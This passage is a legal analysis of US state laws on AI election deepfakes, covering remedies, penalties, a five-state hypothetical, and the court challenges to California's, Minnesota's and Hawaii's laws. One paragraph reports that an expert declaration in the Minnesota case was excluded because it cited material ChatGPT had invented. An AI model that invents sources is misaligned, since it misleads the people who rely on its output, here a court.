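For a candidate, the most useful remedy is a court order that takes the ad down before the election. In most states, according to Wiley's guide, the depicted candidate can seek such an order by suing whoever paid for or sponsored the ad. In Colorado, the candidate files in a district court and must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence. The court must hear the request "at the earliest practical time", which gives the case priority but sets no deadline, so it only partly answers the objection that news publishers raised against California's 2019 law.

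Michigan's procedure is slower by design. The attorney general, the depicted person, an injured candidate or a group representing deceived voters can sue. The judge then reviews the complaint, and if it looks frivolous, the defendant doesn't have to respond until the plaintiff has justified it. The plaintiff must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media was false. The only injunction available is a permanent one at the end of the case, because under the statute a plaintiff "shall not seek preliminary injunctive relief".

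There is a good free-speech argument for that restriction. It prevents a judge from blocking a political ad after a hurried hearing with incomplete evidence, and it makes the law less useful to a candidate who wants to suppress a genuine recording. But it also gives up most of what supporters say the laws are for, because any effect a fake released in late October has on the election will come long before a trial.

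Oregon relies on its secretary of state to ask a court to stop the ad. The court must give the case priority and can act without proof that the ad injured anyone. If the suspected violator is the secretary, a candidate for that office or one of their supporters, the attorney general brings the case instead. The legislature evidently saw the danger of an elected official policing her own race, but the law doesn't address a secretary who favours her party's candidate for governor. Voters can file complaints, but a depicted candidate can't sue under the law because it makes the state's action the "exclusive remedy".

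A candidate in Colorado can later seek compensation for the harm, punitive damages and legal fees. The amount of damages is hard to prove, because somebody would have to estimate what a lost election or a damaged reputation was worth.

Filing an administrative complaint costs much less than suing. In Colorado, anyone can file one with the secretary of state, and a hearing officer who finds a violation must impose a penalty of at least 10 percent of what the campaign spent promoting the unlabelled ad, or at least $100 if it spent nothing. A campaign that spent $200,000 would therefore owe at least $20,000, and the officer can set a higher penalty to deter future violations. Under Michigan's campaign finance law, the maximum fine for a first unlabelled ad is $250 regardless of spending, an amount that might not deter a well-funded committee. Florida residents can complain to the state's elections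 commission, which must provide an expedited hearing.

Criminal penalties are the heaviest and probably the slowest to impose. A first offence under Michigan's election law carries up to 90 days in jail and a $500 fine, and another within five years of a conviction carries up to five years in prison. In Louisiana, someone who omits the label in order to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive a voter faces up to two years in prison and a $2,000 fine.

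Louisiana has a separate law for phone calls, in force since 1 August 2026. According to Phelps Dunbar, a campaign call that uses AI to mimic a public figure, including a federal official, must disclose this at the start. A call like the Biden robocall in New Hampshire would need such a notice. The state's ethics board enforces the law, with fines of up to $2,500 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

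### Maryland's year-round prohibition

Maryland's law, SB 141, took effect on 1 June 2026 after several failed attempts, including versions the state Senate passed in 2024 and 2025. Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms* traces part of the concern about deepfakes to a 2024 case in which a synthetic recording impersonated a high school principal in Pikesville. Legislators used the case, which did not involve an election, to show how fast a fake could ruin a reputation.

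The Maryland General Assembly's *Election Law* (2026) makes it a crime to create, use or spread a deepfake "to produce materially false information", knowingly or with reckless disregard. It covers only fakes that an ordinary person would take as real, but they can depict anyone, including an election official. The ban applies year-round and includes labelled fakes, but exempts satire. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

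According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the bill as introduced covered fakes meant to affect a voter's decision to cast a ballot, to misstate how voting works or what the results were, or to sway people asked to sign a petition. Legislators then added fakes meant to influence whether someone votes "for or against a candidate or ballot issue". This extended a law mainly about voting procedures to campaign attacks, where the free-speech objections are stronger.

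The addition also went further than Maryland's older election crimes. Those already prohibited using fraud to affect whether a person votes, so a fake call telling people to stay home could have been illegal before 2026. They also prohibited using threats, bribery and similar pressure to influence whom a person votes for, but they didn't prohibit using fraud to do so. SB 141 prohibits this only when the fraud uses a deepfake, so the new offence doesn't cover a campaign that tells the same lie in a printed leaflet. The maximum penalty is the same as for bribing or threatening a voter.

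Legislators also added a requirement that may severely limit the law. The deepfake must cause, or its maker must intend it to cause, "harm to a voter, potential voter, or petition". Candidates aren't on that list, and the law doesn't define harm. If someone fakes a candidate's confession, prosecutors would have to argue that deceiving voters harms them. A court might accept that, but the University of Denver scholar writing for the Kansas Press Association concludes that misleading voters about a candidate doesn't automatically violate the law. A forged notice giving the wrong election day would be much easier to prosecute, because it could keep people from voting.

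Only the state can enforce the law, according to Wiley's guide, so a candidate depicted in a fake cannot sue under it. The state's powers to respond quickly are narrower than the ban. They cover only false information about the time, place or manner of an election, its results or voting rights, so they don't apply to a fake that lies only about a candidate. When the state administrator of elections receives a credible report of such false information, the administrator must publish a correction. The administrator may also subpoena records on whom the material targeted and ask a court to order its removal, though not from a platform that merely hosts someone else's post. The State Board of Elections can sue to recover the cost of correcting such information if the falsehood was deliberate or reckless.

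This division answers part of the "Ministry of Truth" objection. Officials can correct a false polling date from their own records, with little room for political judgement, and the law doesn't require them to rule on campaign attacks in the middle of a race. But a prosecutor must still decide afterwards whether an attack was "materially false", and Biometric Update reports that critics think such judgements are too subjective. The possibility of five years in prison may be enough to make someone drop a hard-hitting video.

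The main differences between eight laws in seven states are as follows. "All year" means that the law has no fixed election window.

| Law | What it covers | Effect of a label | When it applies | Who can act | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, election law | Deceptive AI depictions meant to harm a candidate and sway votes | Makes the ad lawful; must stay on screen throughout | 90 days | Prosecutors; the attorney general, depicted person, injured candidate or voter group can sue | Up to 90 days or $500, or both; more for repeat offences |
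| Michigan, campaign finance law | Paid political ads made wholly or substantially with AI | Required; 4 seconds on screen and 3 spoken | All year | The state | Up to $250, then up to $1,000 per violation |
| Florida | AI depictions of a real person's invented action, meant to injure a candidate | Required; at least 4% of picture height | All year | Prosecutors; anyone can complain to the elections commission | Misdemeanor, plus civil penalties |
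| Colorado | AI depictions of a candidate or office holder that falsely seem real | Makes the ad lawful; needs large type and metadata | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | Anyone can complain; the depicted candidate can sue | At least 10% of ad spending, or $100 if none; damages |
| Oregon | Realistic fakes in campaign communications | Required; no set format | All year | Secretary of state or attorney general | Up to $10,000 |
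| Louisiana | AI fakes of candidates in ads seeking votes | Required; must be clear and understandable | All year | Prosecutors | Up to two years or $2,000, or both |
| Maryland | Deepfakes that produce materially false election information | None | All year | The state | Up to five years or $5,000, or both |
| Texas | Videos made to deceive, showing an invented action | None stated | 30 days | Prosecutors | Up to a year or $4,000, or both |

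### One ad in five states

Suppose that on 19 September 2026, 45 days before the midterms, a campaign for a state legislative seat starts running a 30-second television ad that uses AI to make the opponent appear to say she plans to close the district's only hospital. She never said it, and the campaign knows that. The ad looks real and carries no AI label.

In **Michigan**, the ad probably breaks both laws. The missing label alone exposes the campaign to a fine of up to $250. Prosecutors could also bring a misdemeanor case under the election law if they can prove that the campaign had the required intent and that the ad was likely to achieve it. The opponent can sue, but she can't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the ad will most likely still be running on election day. The ad would have been lawful under both laws if the campaign had kept an adequate notice on screen throughout, cited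 the original of any footage it altered and met the rules for paid ads.

In **Texas**, the campaign commits no deepfake offence on that day, because the 30-day period doesn't begin until 4 October. If it keeps buying airtime after that, prosecutors could argue that it's causing the video to be "published or distributed" within the period. The *Election Code* doesn't settle how that phrase applies to an ad that began earlier. The campaign could also argue that the video shows someone speaking, not "performing an action". The deepfake section gives the opponent no right to sue.

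In **Maryland**, the law applies regardless of the date, and labelling the ad would not have been a defence. The campaign knowingly used a deepfake to influence votes, which meets most elements of the offence, so the case would depend on whether voters deceived about a hospital have suffered "harm". The opponent can report the ad but can't sue under SB 141. The elections administrator can't seek its removal either, because the lie isn't about voting.

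The opponent is best placed in **Colorado**. She can ask a district court for an order against the ad and claim damages, and anyone who sees the ad can file a complaint with the secretary of state. If the campaign spent $50,000 on airtime, it faces a penalty of at least $5,000. She still needs a judge to act within 45 days. She would have had no claim under this law if the ad had carried a label that met all of Colorado's rules.

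**North Carolina** has no election deepfake law. Public Citizen's tracker shows that one bill passed the state House in 2024 and another passed the Senate, but both died that December. Two bills from 2025 had not passed by June 2026. The campaign does not need an AI label. The opponent can try suing for defamation, but the case would probably reach judgment after the winner had taken office.

If the two were running for the US Senate, the answers would be less certain. The Colorado and Michigan laws expressly cover federal races, while the Texas law applies only to state-level ones. But Elias Law Group, an election law firm, sees "material questions" about whether federal campaign law overrides Michigan's rules for federal campaigns, and the same doubt applies to Colorado's. A Senate campaign facing a complaint in either state could argue that federal law overrides the state's rules before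 anyone decided whether its ad was a deepfake.

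## 2024 to 2025: federal courts strike down California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad for Kamala Harris on X and YouTube. An AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said she had spent four years under "the tutelage of the ultimate deep state puppet". Kohls put the word "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk, who owns X, shared the video the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". On 17 September he signed AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which applied to the platforms that host it.

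The *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California describes AB 2839 as a response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. But legislators had been working on AB 2655 since February, so the Harris video can't have prompted both bills. Newsom did link the bills to the video. Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, quotes his announcement that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California".

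### AB 2839: a ban on distributing deceptive fakes

AB 2839 took effect immediately, seven weeks before the presidential election. It prohibited anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing an election communication with "materially deceptive content", meaning digitally created or altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take as authentic. The ban covered fakes of

- a candidate, if the fake was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects,
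- an elections official, if it was reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome,
- an elected official doing or saying something connected with a California election, if it was likely to have the same effect on confidence, and
- voting machines, ballots, polling places and other election property, again if it was likely to undermine confidence.

AB 2839 applied from 120 days before any California election, twice as long as the state's 2019 law. For everything except fakes of candidates, it also applied for 60 days afterwards. Anyone who received the content, not just the depicted candidate, could sue for a court order, damages and legal fees, even against a person who had only republished it.

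A label protected only candidates who made deepfakes of themselves, certain broadcasters and publishers, and people who made satire or parody. It did not make other attacks on a candidate lawful. A parody video had to display the notice "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" throughout, in type no smaller than the largest other text in the video. Kohls's lawyers say in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that legislators replaced a full satire exemption with this notice requirement after working with Newsom's office.

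### AB 2655: reporting, removal and labels

AB 2655 applied to websites, apps, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million California users in the previous year. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) sets out the law's clauses. The group is a conservative Christian legal organization that represents some of the challengers, but its brief cites the code section for each duty.

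Suppose a user posts a fake video three weeks before an election, showing a state assembly candidate confessing to a bribe. The platform must give Californians an easy way to report it. Once the candidate reports it, the platform has 36 hours to reply and explain what it has done. If the video meets the law's definition, the platform must remove it within 72 hours of the report and use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove identical or substantially similar copies. If the video appeared five months before the election, outside the 120-day removal period, the platform would instead have to label it as manipulated and inauthentic, with a link to an explanation.

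These duties applied only if the platform knew or recklessly disregarded that the content met the law's conditions. Candidates, elected officials and elections officials who had reported content could ask a court to enforce the law, as could the attorney general and local prosecutors, but none could get damages. Unlike AB 2839, the law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but it didn't define either term.

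### The injunction of October 2024

Kohls's lawyers say they filed suit minutes after Newsom signed the bills. *Kohls v. Bonta* named Attorney General Rob Bonta and Secretary of State Shirley Weber as defendants, and went to Judge John A. Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento. The state did not dispute Kohls's standing. On 2 October Mendez issued a preliminary injunction against almost all of AB 2839. The motion for the injunction did not cover AB 2655, which would not take effect until January.

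In *Alvarez*, the case about the false medal claim, the Supreme Court left room to punish knowing falsehoods that cause real harm, and California argued that AB 2839 punished only those. Mendez replied that the justices meant harms the law already recognised, such as invasion of privacy or the impersonation of a government officer. AB 2839 required no actual injury, only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate's electoral prospects, and Mendez thought almost any altered content could meet that test in somebody's opinion. For example, he said someone might claim that AI-generated approximate turnout figures undermined confidence in the result.

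Mendez went further and wrote that the First Amendment protects even knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. This is probably the weakest part of the order. He relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which bars prosecutions for libelling the government, but the actual malice rule from the same case still lets a candidate win damages over a forged bribery confession.

Mendez called most of AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel". His main ground was that counterspeech was a less restrictive alternative. He quoted Brandeis's "if there be time" sentence, but didn't consider how much time voters would have after a fake released late in a campaign. He also noted that people could already sue for defamation, copyright infringement and invasion of privacy.

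Mendez left one provision in force for the time being, finding it reasonable to require a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio recording and every two minutes in between. He also wrote that labelling rules could be constitutional "if narrowly tailored enough".

California didn't appeal. The court combined Kohls's suit with those of other plaintiffs, including X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer. Rickert had wanted to repost the Harris video and AI images of Donald Trump's arrest but decided not to because of AB 2655.

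### Why AB 2839 failed for good

On 29 August 2025, Mendez permanently ruled against AB 2839 in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). Summary judgment is a ruling made without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the important facts.

California had a serious case for AB 2839, because a convincing deepfake gives voters false evidence, while a harsh opinion or an exaggeration does not. The law covered only authentic-looking fakes spread knowingly and with malice. The state compared these fakes to defamation, and also to fraud because their makers try to change people's votes by deceiving them. It cited the Biden robocall in New Hampshire as a real example. Its expert testified that deepfakes can confuse people into not voting, and that they spread too fast and stay in people's minds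 too well for governments to counteract them. The state argued that the law exempted obvious jokes and required only a label on realistic ones.

Mendez accepted part of this, finding that political deepfakes endanger election integrity and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He did so even though, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, the state's own expert conceded that research on how political deepfakes affect viewers is limited.

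But he rejected the comparisons with fraud and defamation. Fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie and was harmed, but AB 2839 required neither. Defamation law protects reputations, not "electoral prospects", and lets only the injured person sue. AB 2839 let any recipient sue, including a candidate's most committed supporters, who could use lawsuits to harass critics. The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the state, compared the law with those against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly".

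Mendez also read the law as banning fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he called viewpoint discrimination. He found that it discriminated between speakers too, because candidates could publish labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters had easier rules than people like Kohls.

California asked the judge to uphold the law if its lawful uses outnumbered its unlawful ones, as the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) seemed to allow. He answered that a law that discriminates by viewpoint has no lawful uses, so there was nothing to weigh. That reasoning puts any statute limited to harmful fakes at risk. A legislature can avoid the problem by also covering flattering fakes, as Colorado's law does, but then it restricts more speech.

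### The alternatives Mendez named

Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to pass at least strict scrutiny, so California had to prove that less restrictive measures would fail. Mendez suggested that the state could limit the law to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or to provable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. He also suggested letting only injured candidates sue, relying on fact-checking and counterspeech, or paying for public education about AI.

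A ban on false voting information would be easier to defend, and it might well have covered the Biden robocall's misleading message about the primary. The robocall, California's best real example, therefore supports a much narrower law than AB 2839. But the narrower law would not cover the forged bribery confession, which would be left to defamation law and its usual delays.

On speed, Mendez relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who testified that X's Community Notes, which let users attach corrections to posts, and its chatbot Grok were already working as "scalable solutions". That answer is reasonable for a video that spreads on X over several days, but less convincing for a last-minute fake or a robocall, which has nowhere to attach a note. But California had the burden of proof, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that the alternatives wouldn't work.

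He also found the law unconstitutionally vague, meaning that people couldn't tell in advance what it prohibited. For example, a satirical fake of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and offend other voters, so whether it "harms" her prospects depends on who sees it. Kohls could hardly have known whether the law applied to the Harris video, because the state's own position kept changing. In 2024 its lawyers wrote that a voter could have thought the video was real. In 2025 they argued that the plaintiffs' humour wasn't presented as authentic, so the law didn't cover it. When Mendez asked at the hearing whether AB 2839 covered the video, which Newsom had promised to make illegal, the state's lawyer took no position.

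### How a label can ruin a parody

The notice AB 2839 required on parody videos was 64 characters long. If a widescreen video opened with "KAMALA HARRIS" in letters spanning the screen, the notice at that type size would take up four to six lines, depending on the typeface, and cover most or all of the picture. It would have to stay there until the video ended, even after the title disappeared. Kohls said in his complaint that the notice would fill the entire frame of his video, and Mendez agreed in 2024 that the requirement made the video almost unviewable.

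A creator could make room by shrinking every caption, but the label rule would then determine how the video looked. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had earlier rejected a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up only 20 percent of an advertisement, and Mendez cited that case in 2025.

California defended the notice as an ordinary campaign disclosure, like the sponsor notices that the Supreme Court has upheld under a more lenient test. It also offered to drop the type-size rule. Mendez replied that satire is creative work and that a compulsory notice changes its message. "Put simply, a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke," he wrote. Even without the type-size rule, the law would single out comedy. Because the ban on malicious fakes had been struck down, the law would require labels on jokes but not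 on those fakes.

The argument that a label gives away the joke is strongest for deadpan parody, in which a familiar voice says something absurd and the audience has to notice. But Kohls had put "PARODY" in his own title, so he evidently didn't think that every label ruins a joke. A title sits outside the picture, so it doesn't interrupt the performance, though it can disappear when someone copies the clip. The objection to a huge on-screen notice is therefore much stronger than the objection to any disclosure.

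Confusion about satire also helps explain why the state wanted labels. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the fact-checking site Snopes consulted 15 sources about a Babylon Bee article headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" before it recognised the article as satire. Mendez relied on this kind of confusion to show that AB 2839 covered parody, but a supporter of labels could cite it as evidence that some parody needs a label.

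In a broader passage that may matter most for other states, Mendez wrote that laws compelling political speakers to disclose information must pass strict scrutiny, even if they resemble campaign-finance rules. This standard is stricter than his 2024 order and hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decisions on sponsor notices. He also withdrew his approval of the spoken notice for audio. No other court has to follow his opinion, but a challenger could cite it against disclosure laws elsewhere, especially Colorado's, which has the same rule on type size.

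### Section 230 and the platforms

Mendez resolved the AB 2655 case under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute passed in 1996, without deciding whether the California law violated the First Amendment. Section 230 bars treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another". A platform therefore generally isn't liable for hosting a defamatory letter, though a newspaper can be liable for printing the same text. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws.

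Section 230 blocks a claim if

- the defendant provides an interactive computer service,
- the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and
- the content came from someone else.

X and Rumble clearly met the first and third conditions, so the question was whether they met the second. In the ruling he read out on 5 August 2025, which Cahill quotes, Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to take content down is what publishers do, and that adding a label is similar to editing. The reporting duty depended on the removal and labeling duties, so it failed too.

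Another reason he gave for rejecting the reporting duty was that Section 230 separately protects services that provide tools for restricting access to objectionable material, and a platform could be sued under AB 2655 if its reporting tool didn't satisfy the state. This argument is weaker because that protection covers companies that offer such tools, while AB 2655 mainly threatened those that failed to offer an adequate one.

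The practical case for AB 2655 is that a forger may be anonymous or abroad, so only the platform can stop the fake from spreading. According to The Washington Stand, the state's lawyer stressed that the law applied only to large platforms. On appeal, California has argued that a publisher is someone who makes editorial choices, and that AB 2655 left platforms no such choices because they had to remove or label any reported fake that met the definition. The state also says the law didn't make platforms monitor everything users post, since their duties began with a report.

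The challengers answer that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choice. Their argument is stronger under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, which treat liability for failing to remove a user's post as liability for publishing it. They also argue that platforms would still have had decisions to make. Cahill gives the example of a five-second clip from August 2024 in which JD Vance responds to the charge that Republicans are anti-union by saying "sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stops just before he adds that it doesn't fit him or Trump. Every word is real, but the edit reverses his point, and a moderator would have had to decide within 72 hours whether the clip was "materially deceptive".

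Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand. At least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. A platform could be sued for leaving a fake up but not for taking down a genuine video, so the safest policy would be to remove almost anything someone reported. Mendez cited this incentive when he granted the injunction.

The first version of AB 2655 stated that it didn't alter platforms' rights under Section 230, but legislators deleted that clause in March 2024. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the state Senate's Judiciary Committee later acknowledged that the bill would probably face a Section 230 challenge.

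### What the rulings left in force

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, protects only X and Rumble. But in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), the state agreed not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The agreement ends if an appeals court throws out the judgment.

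California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 19 September 2025. Cahill reports that the state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and that the challengers answered in March, supported by eleven outside briefs. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's timeline of the case lists no later step. *Don't California My Arizona*, an article by the law firm Holtzman Vogel that discusses the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, describes the appeal as pending. A win for California on Section 230 wouldn't necessarily revive the law, because courts would still have to decide the First Amendment claims.

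The appeal concerns only AB 2655. The injunction against AB 2839 protects Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. It binds state officials but not the private recipients whom the law allowed to sue. Anyone else facing a claim would have to persuade a judge to follow Mendez's reasoning. That argument seems likely to succeed, and The Babylon Bee has since won a similar case in Hawaii, but it is less certain than an injunction. Kohls also sued over Minnesota's law.

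California's legislature tried to repair AB 2839 with AB 502, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025) describes as narrowing the ban. The bill passed the Senate 30 to 9 and the Assembly 61 to 17 in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502*, and would take effect immediately if Newsom signed it. A separate measure extending the 2019 law became law on 19 September 2026.

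Neither judgment affected AB 2355, the 2024 disclosure law for political committees. The Kohls plaintiffs didn't challenge it, and Kohls would have had little reason to, because he posts as an individual. AB 2355 is also easier to defend because committees already have to put sponsor notices on their ads. However, Mendez's broader view of compelled disclosure would threaten the law if higher courts agreed with him.

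## 2024 to 2026: the challenges to the Minnesota and Hawaii laws

Ten days after he sued California, Christopher Kohls sued Minnesota over the same Kamala Harris video. He had an injunction in the California case by the following week, but he lost in two courts in the Minnesota case, and more than two years later no judge has decided whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment. Hawaii's law was milder than Minnesota's because it let people share deepfakes that carried a label, yet a federal judge permanently blocked it in January 2026. The different outcomes had more to do with how the challengers sued, and in which federal circuit, than with the content of the two laws, which explains little of the difference.

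### Minnesota's offence

Minnesota makes it a crime to share, or agree to share, a realistic deepfake without the depicted person's consent in order to injure a candidate or influence an election. The fake must depend on technology, so a human impressionist commits no offence. The law has no exemption for satire and does not list labelling the deepfake as a defence.

Minnesota's legislature amended the 2023 law in three ways in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The original offence covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake. Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew it was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded whether it was one, which is close to what a politician has to prove in a defamation suit.

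The amendments also changed the election window, which now covers the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the absentee voting period before a primary or general election. The court described these periods as additions to the original 90 days before an election, but FindLaw lists only the new periods. If FindLaw is right, someone could lawfully release a deepfake in late August, before absentee voting for the November election begins.

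The third change was a political penalty. A state or local candidate who is convicted loses the nomination or office, on top of any fine or jail term, and is barred from later appointment to that office and some others. Kohls's lawyers, in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), say the penalty appears to be unique and could only subvert the will of the voters. A legislator who won in November and was convicted in the spring would lose her seat over a video that her voters might have recognised as fake. The argument for the penalty is that a $1,000 fine does little to deter a candidate who could win an election by forgery.

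### A parody that the law didn't cover

Kohls sued on 27 September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House who had shared Elon Musk's post of the Harris video. They asked for a preliminary injunction two weeks later, and Judge Laura Provinzino denied it on 10 January 2025.

To challenge a law before anyone enforces it, a plaintiff must plan speech that the law arguably forbids. Provinzino found that Kohls had no such plans. Minnesota's law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so it excludes parody, which courts define as speech that nobody could reasonably take as stating actual facts. Kohls had put "PARODY" in his titles, and his videos carried a notice that sound or visuals were "significantly edited or digitally generated". The law therefore didn't apply to his videos, and he had no standing.

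Kohls lost, but a federal judge concluded that his videos were legal. A federal court's reading of a state criminal law doesn't bind Minnesota's courts, so a county prosecutor could still argue otherwise. The ruling also makes Minnesota's law closer to a disclosure law than the trackers suggest, because a video falls outside the ban if its label is clear enough that no reasonable viewer would be fooled. Small type in a corner, like the label on the Talarico ad in Texas, might not be enough.

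Franson had standing. One of her posts, an image of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms flew off, was plainly a joke. But she had also posted the Harris video without a parody label, as Musk had, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the leader of Public Citizen had all treated Musk's post as realistic.

Minnesota's lawyers argued that no reasonable person would believe the challenger's video even without a label, although their own expert had testified that viewers often can't tell whether a deepfake is real. California had the same difficulty. A state has to show that deepfakes fool people to justify its law, but it is tempted to end the case by arguing that the challenger's deepfakes are not believable.

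Minnesota had a second expert, Professor Jeff Hancock, who argued that counterspeech could not offset deepfakes. Provinzino excluded his declaration because it cited material that ChatGPT had invented. She decided the injunction on other grounds, so the exclusion did not affect it, but the state lost evidence on counterspeech, the issue that California later lost.

### The sixteen-month delay

Franson lost because she waited too long to ask for an injunction. Walz signed the law on 26 May 2023, and she filed her request on 11 October 2024. Provinzino reasoned that someone facing serious and immediate harm would have gone to court sooner. Kohls had challenged California's law on the day Newsom signed it, which supported this reasoning.

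Franson said she hadn't understood how broad the law was until another legislator posted a reminder about it in July 2024. Provinzino wrote that this explanation "rings especially hollow", since Franson had voted for the bill. Provinzino also treated that vote as a separate reason to refuse the injunction, because it made the harm partly self-inflicted. Franson's lawyer also argued that there had been no elections in 2023, but Minnesota had held state and local elections that year.

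Kohls and Franson appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states. A three-judge panel ruled against them on 9 February 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton (2026) agreed with Provinzino about the standing of each plaintiff and about the delay. Kohls earns his living from people sharing his videos, and he had also argued that the law would discourage them from doing so. But he had no evidence that the law had deterred anyone or that he had lost income, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

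Franson argued that her delay should be measured from the 2024 amendments. Colloton answered that the amendments changed only the law's timing and penalties. He left out the change to the required mental state, but this doesn't help Franson, because that change narrowed the offence and gave her no new reason to fear it.

Her better argument was that the Supreme Court has called even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom an irreparable injury. If the law is unconstitutional, it does as much harm in its seventeenth month as in its first. Colloton replied that the Court also expects "reasonable diligence" from people who seek preliminary injunctions, including in speech cases. That is a fair rule for emergency relief, but it can make it hard for a satirist to choose when to sue. The state can object that she has no particular video in mind if she sues as soon as a law passes, or that she waited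 too long if she sues once she has one.

In March 2026 Kohls and Franson asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the case. In their petition, by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), they pointed out that the word "PARODY" appears in the title of Kohls's video but not in the video itself, so anyone who copies the clip does not copy the label. The panel's reasoning therefore protects Kohls but puts people who share his work, as Franson did, at legal risk. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian legal group, supported the petition, but the court denied it.

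### X Corp. v. Ellison

X sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 23 April 2025, according to MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025). The company asked the court to block the law permanently, arguing that it violates the First Amendment, is unconstitutionally vague and conflicts with Section 230, the federal statute on which a court decided the case against California's AB 2655.

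X's main complaint is that Minnesota's law gives platforms an incentive to remove too much. The California judge cited the same incentive against AB 2655, but Minnesota's law threatens criminal charges. According to the Star Tribune, X argued that the law pushes platforms "to err on the side of removing" doubtful posts. X proposed its Community Notes and chatbot as alternatives. Newsday reported that Ellison's office was already arguing in the Kohls case that deepfakes are a real and growing threat to free elections.

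Provinzino, who was also the judge in this case, put X's constitutional claims on hold in July 2025 until the Eighth Circuit had ruled on Kohls's appeal. She let the Section 230 claim go ahead, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025).

On 2 December she also dismissed that claim, for lack of standing. Minnesota punishes only people who share a deepfake intending to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and X had no evidence that it ever shares deepfakes with that intent. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding that X "is agnostic about a user's motivation" for posting a deepfake, which X's lawyer had admitted at the hearing.

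X did not have this problem in California, because AB 2655 directly specified what platforms had to remove and label. Minnesota's law requires less of platforms, which makes it harder for them to challenge but also less useful to candidates. If X lacks the intent that the law requires, a candidate who wants a fake taken down has to pursue whoever posted it.

X then amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked Provinzino to dismiss it, arguing that X still hadn't shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Provinzino appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December, so Minnesota's ban was in force during the midterms.

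### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's legislature passed Act 191 in 2024 with one vote against it in the Senate and none in the House. The legislature didn't add an exemption for parody and satire, although the Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, had asked for one, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the law's terms. From the first working day of February in an election year until the general election, about nine months, nobody could recklessly distribute a realistic fake "in reckless disregard of the risk" of

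- harming a candidate's reputation,
- harming a candidate's electoral prospects, or
- changing how people vote.

The law covered only advertisements, but it defined an advertisement as almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side.

The fake was lawful if it carried a label stating that the speech or conduct never happened. The label had to match the size of the largest other text and, in a video, stay on screen throughout. If the maker had altered existing material, the label also had to cite the original. A first violation was a petty misdemeanor. The depicted person could sue for damages, and so could any organisation representing voters whom the fake was likely to deceive.

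The Babylon Bee sued on 4 June 2025 with Dawn O'Brien, who criticises Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, on social media. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Donald Trump endorsing Green and of Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled". She said she would stay silent rather than add a label or risk a penalty.

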